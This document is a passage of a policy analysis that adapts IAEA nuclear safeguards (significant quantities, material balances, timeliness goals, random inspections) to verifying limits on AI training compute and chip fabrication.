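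Enforcement is a bigger problem for the limit than the reader's objection, and MIRI largely concedes this, writing that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The draft reflects this difficulty by giving smaller existing clusters longer to register. Clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents have one day, those above 1,000 have ten days, those above 100 have a hundred days, and the rest have two years.

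Sixteen chips would make a poor significant quantity. The 16-chip limit determines which clusters owners have to declare, but that doesn't mean inspectors at a fab have to notice 16 missing chips. A cheat would need 60 clusters of that size to perform 10^24 operations in a month, and the draft forbids connecting them for a joint run.

Once a cheat has spread 1,000 diverted chips over a few ordinary buildings, inspectors may never find them, so the fab's accounts could be the last good chance to notice the diversion. This favors a threshold of around 1,000 chips over one of 100,000, because inspectors could probably find 100,000 diverted chips later by their power use.

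The existing black market is an argument for the higher figure. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, roughly 100 to 1,000 times the 962 in the table. Another 962 would make little difference to a state with access to that many. The lower threshold makes sense only once the parties have located most of the chips already in circulation, which the draft requires them to do.

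### No critical mass

A few chips can complete a large training run if they have enough time, whereas a few hundred grams of plutonium won't explode however long the owner waits. A run of 10^24 operations takes 962 H100-months, which a cheat can supply with 962 H100s for one month, 80 for a year, or 16 for five years.

Memory sets a loose lower limit on the number of chips, because they have to hold the model while they train it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so sixteen H100s can hold about 80 billion parameters. Frontier models are often larger, but a model of that size can be trained with 10^24 operations.

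Patience also has a cost when algorithms are improving. Suppose a cheat wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The cheat has to choose an algorithm at the start. A run of *t* years performs operations in proportion to *t*, but its algorithm is *t* years old at the end, so its value is proportional to

*t* / *g*^*t*

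This is greatest when *t* = 1 / ln *g*. If *g* is 3, the best length is 11 months, and anyone planning a longer run would do better to start later with a better algorithm. If *g* is 6, the best length is under seven months. Completing 10^24 operations in those times would take 88 and 144 H100s respectively, or two to four wafers.

The table's choice of one month therefore favors the inspectors, because the significant quantity would be seven to eleven times smaller against a patient cheat. The right value of *T* depends on how long a hidden cluster could run undetected, so the amount and the detection time are linked in a way they aren't for plutonium. Inspectors could tolerate the loss of several hundred chips if they could reliably find any secret data center within a month, but they couldn't tolerate the loss of 80 if hidden clusters could run for a year.

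Another commenter on MIRI's proposal raised the extreme case in which 10^20 operations are enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many in 27 hours. No inspectorate could enforce a threshold of one chip, so the approach works only if dangerous training continues to require a lot of hardware.

### Better algorithms shrink the threshold

MIRI assumes that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a figure from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*. MIRI adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts the factor at about six a year.

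*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a lower estimate. This Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the head of SemiAnalysis. They trained models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better models 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But their runs used only public methods and at most 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the draft's limit, so the gains at leading companies could easily be larger.

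The next table gives the number of H100s that would match, in a month, what 962 can do at the start.

| Years later | 1.9-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 962 | 962 | 962 |
| 1 | 510 | 321 | 160 |
| 2 | 270 | 107 | 27 |
| 3 | 140 | 36 | 4 or 5 |

The threshold falls below one wafer's worth of accelerators in less than three years at the threefold rate, and in about 21 months at the sixfold rate. After that, lowering the threshold further makes no difference at the fab, because inspectors would already have to account for every wafer.

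All these rates come from a period when anyone could do AI research. The draft would ban most research on better training algorithms because Scher and colleagues expect progress to undermine any limit on chips. If the ban worked, the threshold could stay where it was for much longer. But if most of the gains come from data, as Patel and Han's result suggests, a cheat could obtain them by copying a good collection of text, without doing any forbidden research. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery would reduce the 962 to 134.

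The threshold of 10^26 operations already looks too high to identify frontier models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) adds that many took far fewer and that they include models that advanced the frontier. A state could therefore train a comparable model in a month with fewer than 96,200 H100s, and inspectors who looked only for that many would miss it.

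Recent progress has also been uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss falls both when companies use more computation and when they use it better, so these figures don't measure algorithmic progress alone. They do suggest that a threshold based on the previous three years' trend could have been badly wrong within months.

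### Who may change the number

The IAEA has reviewed its significant quantities several times without changing them. The US government withdrew its AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it, which it could do because the rule was its own. Rival states need thresholds that are easier to change than the IAEA's but harder to change than one government's rule.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement lets its technical body propose new values for the training limits and the cluster size. The members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, can each veto a proposal. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The parties also review the whole agreement every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues say may be too long.

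The emergency power is fast enough, because even at the sixfold rate the computation needed falls by only about 14 percent in 30 days. The veto is the weak point, because a state preparing to cheat could refuse to approve a stricter limit, and the old one would return on day 31. A limit left unchanged for three years becomes 27 times too lenient at the threefold rate and 216 times too lenient at the sixfold rate.

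Reversing the default would help. The parties could agree in advance that the significant quantity falls by a set factor every year unless the council unanimously decides to keep it. A veto would then let the reduction go ahead. But if the research ban succeeds and progress stalls, fabs would pay for tighter accounting that brings no benefit, and a single party could stop the council from ending the reductions.

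Tests could make the yearly factor less arbitrary. The draft lets the technical body evaluate models trained within the limits to decide whether the limits should change. Pretraining loss is one possible measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. As Kaplan points out, loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns skills such as writing code. Inspectors also can't convert missing wafers into loss. But if permitted models reached a much lower loss with the same number of operations, or did much better on tests of skill, the technical body would have good grounds to lower the threshold.

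The conversion from operations to wafers needs its own updates, because chips and scanners improve too. Sixteen H100-equivalents is about three of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. The agreement could state its significant quantity in operations and have engineers recalculate the chips, wafers and passes every year, so that negotiators would argue only about the harm.

### Dies, wafers and machine time

The IAEA sets a higher amount for low-enriched uranium because further enrichment loses some of the material, but it accounts for the slower route from spent fuel with a longer conversion time. Under the same approach, a part-made wafer would have a longer conversion time than a finished accelerator because a thief would take longer to use it, but that delay alone would not raise the wafer's threshold.

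The same approach works for chips. For a run of 10^24 operations, it gives:

| Form | One significant quantity | What the cheat still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | 962 | A place to run them |
| Working logic dies | 962, plus packaging losses | Memory and packaging |
| Finished wafers | 22 at 70% yield, 16 if every die works | Testing, sawing, memory and packaging |
| Part-made wafers | The same as finished wafers | A fab to complete the layers, then all of the above |
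| EUV machine time | 305 passes | Blank wafers and every other step |

A part-made wafer should count for more than the passes it has already received. If a wafer with 7 of its 14 EUV passes counted as half, a cheat could take 43 of them, which would count as 21.5 wafers, just under the threshold. Finishing them in another fab would yield about 1,900 accelerators, twice the significant quantity. A state would need a second fab to do this, but inspectors can't assume that no hidden fab exists.

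Inspectors should also add the different forms together. Ten missing wafers and 600 missing accelerators are each below the threshold, but together they are equivalent to 1,041 accelerators, which is above it. Memory should be counted separately, since dies and memory stacks are useless for this purpose without each other. An H100 has five working stacks of HBM, so the matching quantity of memory is about 4,800 stacks.

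### One whole scanner

Nobody sets a significant quantity for a single centrifuge. At 2.5 SWU a year, one P-1 would take more than 2,000 years to make one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium. The reference EUV scanner, by contrast, needs 4.5 hours to print the dies for a run of 10^24 operations and 19 days for a run of 10^26. In a year it could print the dies for more than 1,900 of the smaller runs.

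One EUV scanner is therefore a significant quantity by every row of the table except the last, which is the scanner's own yearly output, so the count of EUV scanners has to be exact. One immersion DUV scanner is also significant by this test. With the 20 percent yield reported for SMIC, it could print the dies for 10^24 operations in about 33 hours. But one missing DUV scanner among several hundred would be much harder to find than a missing EUV scanner.

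A scanner can't make chips without the rest of a fab, so it resembles indirect-use material with a long conversion time. That delay gives inspectors a chance to respond, but doesn't make the scanner less significant.

The draft would let the council cap yearly production of AI chips so that no party can build up a stock and then leave the agreement. If the council allowed a million H100-equivalents a year (an invented figure), making them would take six and a half scanner-months, or a little over half of one machine's yearly capacity. Existing fabs have many times that capacity, so limiting the number of machines would not be enough to enforce a cap, and inspectors would have to monitor what the declared scanners print.

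### The suspected scanner in China

A dispute in June 2026 is an example of an allegation about a single machine. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. Bloomberg had reported the meetings, citing people familiar with the talks.

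ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. Its scanners are about the size of a school bus, weigh around 180 tonnes and need constant servicing. ASML argued that nobody could move one, let alone run it, without the company's knowledge. In a further response, it called the rumors "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (quoted in Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

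Unnamed senior US officials claimed to have indications that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, which the company denies. The US government made no evidence public. The officials said the information was too sensitive to share, and the Commerce Department didn't answer Bloomberg's questions about proof. Gore-Langton notes that the United States had aired similar suspicions before without producing evidence. No later public finding appears to have settled the matter.

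ASML's argument about size and servicing is plausible, and the public evidence supports its denial more than the accusation. But neither side could do much to convince the other, and Bloomberg described the company as having to prove a negative.

An inspectorate could come close to proving that no complete ASML EUV scanner is in China. ASML knows the serial number and destination of every EUV scanner it has built, so inspectors could visit each customer, match the machines to the list, and check any that the owners had scrapped or resold. This check is feasible because the scanners are few and very large, and no one could do the same for 962 accelerators.

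It would not rule out a scanner assembled from parts, or one that China had built itself. The officials' claim about EUV-related equipment concerns assembly from parts. An agreement that treats one scanner as a significant quantity would also need to track light sources, optics and other major modules, including spares. Inspectors would have to look for Chinese-built machines by other means.

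## How small a diversion the accounts could reveal

Inspectors could notice a missing EUV scanner by checking serial numbers against ASML's list. But one person can lift a carrier of wafers, and its absence may show only in the fab's accounts. Nuclear inspectors have used similar accounts for decades, with discouraging results at large plants.

### The material balance

A nuclear plant closes its books by taking a physical inventory and comparing it with what the records imply. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

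opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = MUF

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg, ships 390 kg and finds 108 kg at the end. It should have 110 kg, so the MUF is 2 kg.

A MUF of 2 kg can arise without any theft. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) lists more ordinary causes, including powder stuck in cracks and pores of the equipment, scrap that is hard to measure, and incompetent operators. The MUF can also be negative, in which case the plant seems to have gained material.

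The IAEA expects a MUF of zero at plants where the material stays in countable items, such as the fuel assemblies at most reactors, and any other result calls for an investigation. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases have to measure their material, and every measurement has some error, so the IAEA expects their MUF to differ from zero.

### Why a loss has to be 3.3 standard deviations

Measurement error limits how small a loss inspectors can detect. Even if a plant loses nothing, its MUF scatters around zero with a standard deviation of σ, so about two-thirds of the results fall within one σ of zero. If inspectors accept false alarms in 5 percent of balances, they set the alarm level at 1.645σ, which random error alone exceeds that often.

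If someone removes an amount *L*, the results scatter around *L* instead of zero. For 95 percent of them to exceed the alarm level, *L* has to be another 1.645σ above it:

*L* = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

With a σ of 2 kg, inspectors would raise the alarm at an apparent loss of 3.3 kg and could reliably detect an actual loss of 6.6 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg of plutonium with the same confidence, they would need a σ of 2.4 kg or less.

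The factor of 3.29 depends on how many false alarms and missed diversions the inspectors accept. The Office of Technology Assessment gives 2.93σ for a 90 percent chance of detection. The IAEA uses a stricter alarm threshold for diversion, 3σ, according to *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009). False alarms are then very rare, but a loss of 3σ has only a 50 percent chance of triggering the alarm. A 95 percent chance requires a loss of 4.6σ.

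Lyman argued in a 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as airports do. Raising the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent would lower the detectable loss only from 3.29σ to 2.49σ. Lyman and two coauthors acknowledged in 2014 that frequent false alarms may also lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Better measurement helps much more, since halving σ halves the detectable loss.

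### A large enrichment plant

The IAEA publishes the accuracy it expects when different kinds of plant close their balances. It set these values in the 1970s from operating experience:

| Type of plant | Expected σ as a share of the material |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% |
| Scrap storage | 4% |
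| Waste storage | 25% |

Enrichment plants have the smallest percentage error on the list, but large ones process so much uranium that even this error can amount to about one significant quantity. A plant with a capacity of 3,000 tonnes of separative work a year might make reactor fuel at 4.5 percent uranium-235 and leave 0.3 percent in the tails. It would then take in about 4,900 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing 35 tonnes of uranium-235. A σ of 0.2 percent of that uranium-235 is 70 kg, close to the 75 kg in one significant quantity of indirect-use uranium. The smallest loss that inspectors could detect with 95 percent confidence is about 230 kg, or three significant quantities.

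Boyer and colleagues get similar results for a plant of this size. They estimate one standard deviation (σ) at about 1 significant quantity of feed, 0.7 of enriched product and 0.4 of tails. With the alarm set at 3σ, a state could divert 1.9 significant quantities of product and have an even chance of going undetected. Further enrichment at a hidden plant would convert that product into roughly five direct-use significant quantities.

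### Large plutonium plants

Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and their accuracy is five times worse. In the best-known calculation, published in 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considered the plant then planned at Rokkasho in Japan, which would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With a σ of 1 percent and one balance a year, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

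The Office of Technology Assessment did the same calculation in 1995 and got 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities, because it assumed slightly less plutonium in the fuel. Under Miller's assumptions, the chance of an alarm is about 6 percent when one significant quantity is missing and 5 percent when nothing is, so the annual balance provides almost no evidence of whether one bomb's worth of plutonium is gone.

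For a time the IAEA relaxed its goal to match what the accounts could reveal. Its "accountancy verification goal" was 8 kg or 3.3 percent of a plant's yearly plutonium throughput, whichever was larger. The IAEA dropped this goal from its 1991 criteria. Lyman suspects the change served to hide how poor the accounts were, though others saw it as a move to stricter standards.

The 1 percent in these calculations is a general expectation, and a modern plant may do better. The designers of Thorp, a large British reprocessing plant, aimed for a σ of about 6.7 kg on the yearly balance. Even if they had achieved it, the detectable loss would have been 22 kg, nearly three significant quantities.

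Lyman's examples from operating plants suggest that the problem is at least as bad in practice. At a Japanese plutonium fuel plant at Tokai, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed the plutonium was stuck in the equipment, but could measure it there only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kg. After a public dispute, it spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. The operator's explanation was apparently correct, but it took years to confirm.

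### More frequent balances, cameras and seals

More frequent balances help because less material passes through the plant between them. At Rokkasho's planned capacity, about 144 kg of plutonium would pass through each week. One percent of that is 1.4 kg, so a weekly balance could reveal a sudden loss of 4.7 kg, well under one significant quantity. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week.

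The IAEA's alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator estimates the plutonium in each tank and vessel while the plant is running. By 1995 some experts thought this could reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg at a large plant. One study cited by the Office of Technology Assessment put the smallest detectable loss at 17 kg if it was sudden and 24 kg if it was gradual. A gradual loss is harder to detect because only a small part of it appears in each balance, so analysts have to look for a trend across many balances.

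Thorp had such a system, which its operator described as fully operational in 2001. A pipe there later leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed, and the spilled liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting staff found the first sign of trouble before the safety instruments did, but a system meant to detect a loss of 8 kg within a month should have found the leak much sooner.

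The IAEA also relies on containment and surveillance, which includes seals, cameras and other ways of noticing that someone has moved material. Inspectors study a plant's design during construction to rule out hidden pipes. These measures make diversion harder, but σ doesn't reflect them. Diversion is also physically difficult early in the process, when 8 kg of plutonium is dissolved in about 4,000 liters of intensely radioactive liquid that a thief would have to pipe out through heavy shielding. IAEA officials have argued that all these measures together can safeguard large plants. Their case is weakened because nobody can say how much a camera raises the probability of detection. Kuperman and colleagues add that cameras and seals can't cover all of a plant's pipes, valves and pumps.

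Gregory Jones, a nuclear analyst (not the chip consultant), goes further in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?* (2020). He concludes that such plants don't belong in countries without nuclear weapons. His reasons include measurement error and the risk that a state could openly seize the material.

*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) describes automatic monitors that would let inspectors follow the material balance almost continuously. Some would measure the enrichment of the gas in the main pipes, and others would weigh the cylinders as they fill and empty. Inspectors would share the scales with the operator, so Goldston and colleagues also want flow meters under IAEA seal. A chip agreement would have the same problem with exposure logs, which inspectors would also share with the operator.

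### Three balances for a chip fab

A fab has an advantage over all these plants, because wafers are countable items. Inspectors could keep one balance for wafers, one for scanner passes and one for dies:

wafers in process at the start + wafers started − wafers finished − wafers scrapped − wafers used up in tests − wafers in process at the end = missing wafers

passes logged − passes needed for the recorded layers − rework passes − test passes = unexplained passes

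dies on finished wafers − working dies shipped or in stock − rejected dies = missing dies

These equations require no weighing or chemical analysis, so all three results should be zero in an honest fab with good records. The uncertainty comes from the operator's explanations, since an operator could record secret passes as rework or tests, good wafers as scrap, and working dies as rejects.

Nuclear accounts have the same weakness. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries such as discards and transfers to waste, which an operator can adjust to bring the MUF to any desired value unless inspectors verify them. In a fab, entries for scrap, rework, tests and rejected dies could all be adjusted in the same way. Test wafers are the most useful to a cheat because one false entry can hide both a diverted wafer and the passes used to make it.

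### A fab with 20 scanners

Take a fab with 20 reference scanners, each making about 49,300 EUV passes a month, for a total of 985,500. Suppose that 2 percent of the passes are rework and 4 percent are tests. Inspectors can confirm the rework to within a tenth of its total and the tests to within a fifth. (All four figures are assumptions for the sake of the example, and an inspectorate would need measured rates from each fab.)

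| Use | Passes a month | Passes inspectors can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded product layers | 926,370 | 0 |
| Rework | 19,710 | 1,971 |
| Tests | 39,420 | 7,884 |
| Total | 985,500 | 9,855 |

The unconfirmed passes are 1 percent of the total. At 14 passes per wafer, they are enough for 704 wafers a month, or about 31,000 H100-class accelerators. That would be about 372,000 accelerators a year.

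A cheating operator would find it hard to use all 704 wafers, because they would also need time on every other machine in the fab and about 41,000 DUV passes, which the operator would have to explain in a separate account. Inspectors who checked only the EUV logs would miss these chances to find them.

If the fab openly makes AI chips, an operator can divert them in two easier ways, without extra passes. The product layers in the table correspond to about 66,200 wafers a month. An operator who reports 2 percent of them as scrap when only 1 percent are can remove 662 good wafers, enough for 29,000 accelerators. An operator who reports a yield of 70 percent when it is really 71 can remove about 42,000 working dies. An operator can therefore conceal more chips with a one-point error in yield than with a 1 percent error in passes, and inspectors are least able to judge yield from outside.

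### Which thresholds the accounts could support

The next table treats the 1 percent as a standard deviation (σ) and applies the same rule as for plutonium, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. It assumes the cheat takes the whole amount in one month. The last column gives the largest σ at which inspectors would still have a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss. The fab's σ is 9,855 passes.

| Candidate threshold | H100-equivalents | Chance of detection at this fab | Largest σ for 95% detection |
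|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations in a month | 10 | 5% | 1 pass |
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft | 16 | 5% | 1.5 passes |
| 10^23 in a month | 96 | 5% | 9 passes |
| 10^24 in a month (draft's ban) | 962 | 5% | 93 passes |
| AI Diffusion Rule, one buyer | 1,700 | 6% | 164 passes |
| 10^25 in a month (EU law) | 9,620 | 9% | 928 passes |
| AI Diffusion Rule, one country | 49,900 | 49% | 4,800 passes |
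| 10^26 in a month (California law) | 96,200 | 93% | 9,300 passes |
| One scanner's yearly output | 1.86 million | Over 99% | 180,000 passes |

A diversion at any of the five lowest thresholds would hardly raise the chance of an alarm. With accounts this good, inspectors could barely support the threshold for 10^26 operations. Halving the error would let them support a threshold of 49,900. They would need an error below 0.1 percent for the 10^25 threshold and below 0.01 percent for the draft's ban. As a share of annual output, the 962 accelerators in the draft's ban are about one-fortieth the size of a significant quantity at Rokkasho.

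The table is too optimistic because a dishonest operator chooses what to record as a test, whereas measurement errors at a plutonium plant are partly random. If the operator overstates tests by the same amount every month, the false figure becomes the normal one and never sets off an alarm. An operator who diverted 31,000 accelerators a month this way would have enough for a run of 10^26 operations in just over three months.

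The Office of Technology Assessment noticed a similar danger in near-real-time accountancy. Inspectors need a period of honest operation to learn what normal variation looks like, and an operator could spoil that baseline by adding and removing material at random. The IAEA planned to compare each plant with similar ones elsewhere, but there were very few of them, just as there are very few leading chip fabs.

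### Replacing estimates with counts

Inspectors can detect much smaller diversions in a fab if they count wafers instead of estimating losses. The operator could keep every scrapped and test wafer in sealed storage until inspectors had counted it and watched its destruction. Rejected dies could go into the same storage, and inspectors could retest a sample to check the reported yield. If the scanner logs recorded a serial number for each wafer, a genuine rework pass would appear as a repeat of the same layer on the same wafer. Plutonium plants cannot track liquids this way because liquids cannot carry serial numbers.

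Even exact counts wouldn't reveal what is on the wafers. A cheat could declare a batch of AI chips as phone processors, and all three balances would still come to zero as long as the entries matched. To catch this, inspectors would have to look at the wafers, and the sampling formula for cans of plutonium gives the number. Suppose that all 66,200 wafers a month are declared as phone processors, that they take 14 EUV passes each, and that one look at a wafer always reveals the design. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false wafer, inspectors would have to examine:

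| Hidden accelerators | Hidden wafers | Wafers to examine each month |
|---|---|---|
| 962 | 22 | 6,600 |
| 9,620 | 218 | 700 |
| 96,200 | 2,180 | 70 |

A small team could easily examine seventy wafers a month. Examining 6,600, a tenth of the fab's output, is realistic only with automatic equipment on the production line. Inspectors might do better to control the masks, since a fab can't print an accelerator without the masks for it, and a product has only dozens of them. They could register each mask and put a sealed reader where masks enter the scanner. A threshold of about 1,000 accelerators would depend on controls like these, with the accounts as a second check.

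## From timeliness goals to inspection intervals

Better accounts let inspectors notice smaller diversions, and more frequent inspections let them notice diversions sooner. The IAEA bases its inspection schedule on the time a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts. A chip agreement could start from the time needed to turn diverted dies, wafers or scanners into a working computing cluster.

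### Conversion times and detection goals

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives a conversion time and a detection goal for each kind of material. The 2022 edition has the same conversion times.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
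| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment, and thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The conversion time ends when the metal parts are finished. It does not include the time needed to move the material to the conversion plant or assemble the bomb. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. It makes these assumptions about every state because it cannot rule out hidden capabilities.

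Cochran checks the estimate for metal against the Hiroshima bomb. He calculates that the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge had not produced enough uranium for the bomb before about 14 July 1945, and the last parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. If transport from Oak Ridge took two days, Los Alamos must have made the last parts in nine days or less. He thinks three weeks is too long for compounds, since a small shielded workshop could turn several significant quantities of plutonium compounds into metal within days.

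Under the 2001 definition, detection time is the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and it should roughly equal the conversion time. For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the timeliness goal equals the longest estimated conversion time. For metal, the goal is at least three times the conversion time, which Cochran calls puzzling.

According to an earlier IAEA booklet (1985), the agency derived its timeliness goals by adapting detection times to conditions at each facility, and the goals also reflected "the available safeguards resources". The one-month goal is therefore partly a budget decision. Cochran also objects that a month is too short for diplomacy, or even for the IAEA's staff and governing board to get a report to the UN Security Council.

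Inspectors have often missed even these goals. According to *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Washington think tank FDD, the IAEA fully met its timeliness goals in 2000 at 85 percent of facilities with direct-use material. It partially met them at another 7 percent, which could mean skipping the required checks in up to three of every ten intervals. The IAEA's internal report for 2015 no longer included these results. An agreement on chips should require inspectors to report such results, because member states can't otherwise tell whether inspectors are following the schedule.

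The 2022 glossary defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on a state's path to a weapon. Planners use this estimate to decide how often to inspect. The definition would suit chips because the path from a blank wafer to a trained model has many steps, and inspectors who miss the first may still detect the packaging of the chips or the building of the cluster.

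### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The timeliness goals apply to *abrupt* diversion. In the 2001 glossary, the IAEA calls a diversion abrupt if a state takes at least one significant quantity in less than one material balance period (usually a year). A diversion is *protracted* if the state takes the same amount in small portions over the whole period. The 2022 edition describes an abrupt diversion as a single action, and adds that a smaller amount can count if it is a large share of the stock.

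A draft ban on training runs of 10^24 operations implies a threshold of 962 H100-class accelerators, or 22 wafers. A cheat could take all 22 wafers in one carrier, or two a month for eleven months. The 2001 wording is better for a fab because it covers the cases in between. Removing eleven wafers a week for two weeks is not a single action, but inspectors should treat the loss as abrupt.

Frequent visits do little to detect a protracted diversion, because only a small part of the loss occurs between visits. The IAEA relies on the material balance for these cases. Diverting 96,200 accelerators, the threshold derived from a run of 10^26 operations, would take about 182 wafers a month for a year. That is under 0.3 percent of the output of the 20-scanner fab in the earlier example, and an operator could hide it among rework and test wafers unless inspectors counted those too.

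The 2022 glossary also lists borrowing as a way to hide a diversion. An operator brings in material from another plant while inspectors are present, then sends it back. Serial numbers on accelerators make this harder, but a data center could still fill its racks with another site's chips and swap the labels. Inspectors can prevent borrowing by visiting both sites on the same day.

### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

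Enrichment plants are the closest nuclear precedent for a fab because they can make a significant quantity between visits. In the early 1980s, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Australia worked out the first model approach for inspecting centrifuge plants, through the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. According to the physicist Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, some inspections took place outside the cascade halls, where the centrifuges run. Others took inspectors inside, with an element of surprise to deter the operator from making highly enriched uranium between routine visits. The approach limited access because operators worried about their trade secrets.

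*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) reports that the IAEA typically made 4 to 14 of these unannounced visits a year. Inspectors usually asked to enter the hall within two hours of giving notice. They looked for new pipes or withdrawal equipment and took swipe samples to detect highly enriched uranium. The aim was to detect the production and diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

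Durst and colleagues do not explain how the IAEA chose 4 to 14 visits. The one-month goal is about the time a plant with a capacity of 64 tonnes of separative work a year would need to make one significant quantity from natural uranium. A plant with a capacity of about 19 tonnes a year would take as long if it had enough uranium already enriched to 5 percent. Monthly visits would roughly match the production time at plants of these sizes.

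Modern plants are far larger. Goldston and colleagues consider one with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes a year and a month's stock of uranium enriched to 5 percent. If the operator reconnected all its cascades, it could make 13 significant quantities in three days of enrichment. The IAEA acknowledges in a 2019 guide for plant designers that making a significant quantity could take less time than it had previously considered.

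No inspectorate could visit every few hours, so Goldston and colleagues propose relying on instruments. The operator has to change the pipework before it can make weapons-grade uranium this way, and seals, gas detectors and cameras could reveal the work. Each instrument might send a two-bit signal every six hours, showing whether it works and whether a person needs to check something. Inspectors stationed nearby could then ask for access at two hours' notice. Goldston and colleagues want false alarms to be extremely rare, since each one would burden both the IAEA and the operator with an inspection.

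### The chance that a random visit comes in time

Suppose inspectors hold a lottery every morning to decide whether to visit, with odds that average *n* visits a year. If evidence of cheating is visible for *d* days, the chance of at least one visit in that time is

chance = 1 − (1 − *n*/365)^*d*

| Average visits a year | Evidence visible for 3 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 28% | 63% |
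| 12 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 14 | 11% | 69% | 97% |
| Visits needed for a 90% chance | 196 | 27 | 9 |

Inspections in the range that Durst and colleagues report are therefore unlikely to detect anything that leaves traces for only a few days. Even for a month-long operation, the chance of detection is between 28 and 69 percent. Swipe samples improve the odds because particles of enriched uranium stay on surfaces after production stops, which makes *d* larger.

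The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize what they see. If they recognize it only half the time, 14 visits are only as effective as seven, and the chance of detecting a 30-day operation falls from 69 to 44 percent.

Fixed monthly visits would catch anything visible for a full month, but an operator who knows the dates can fit any shorter activity between visits. One visit on a random day of each month isn't much better, because an operator who sees the inspectors leave on the 3rd knows they won't return before the 1st of the next month. If a daily lottery with the same odds each day decides whether inspectors visit, the date of the last visit doesn't help the operator predict the next one.

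Random visits work best when the operator has to commit to its records beforehand. At some enrichment plants, the operator enters cylinder movements in an electronic "mailbox" before it knows whether inspectors will come. According to the IAEA's 2019 guide, this can provide the same verification with fewer inspection days. A fab could likewise declare each day's wafers, layers and products before that day's inspection lottery.

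An operator given two hours' notice cannot hide new pipework, but a worker can remove a carrier of wafers in minutes. Inspectors at a fab would therefore need automatic tracking of carriers, or the right to freeze all shipments as soon as they give notice. Durst and colleagues note that some countries do not allow unannounced visits at night or on weekends. This restriction would make it harder to catch a scanner during an undeclared job, but would matter less for finding wafers, which stay in the fab for weeks.

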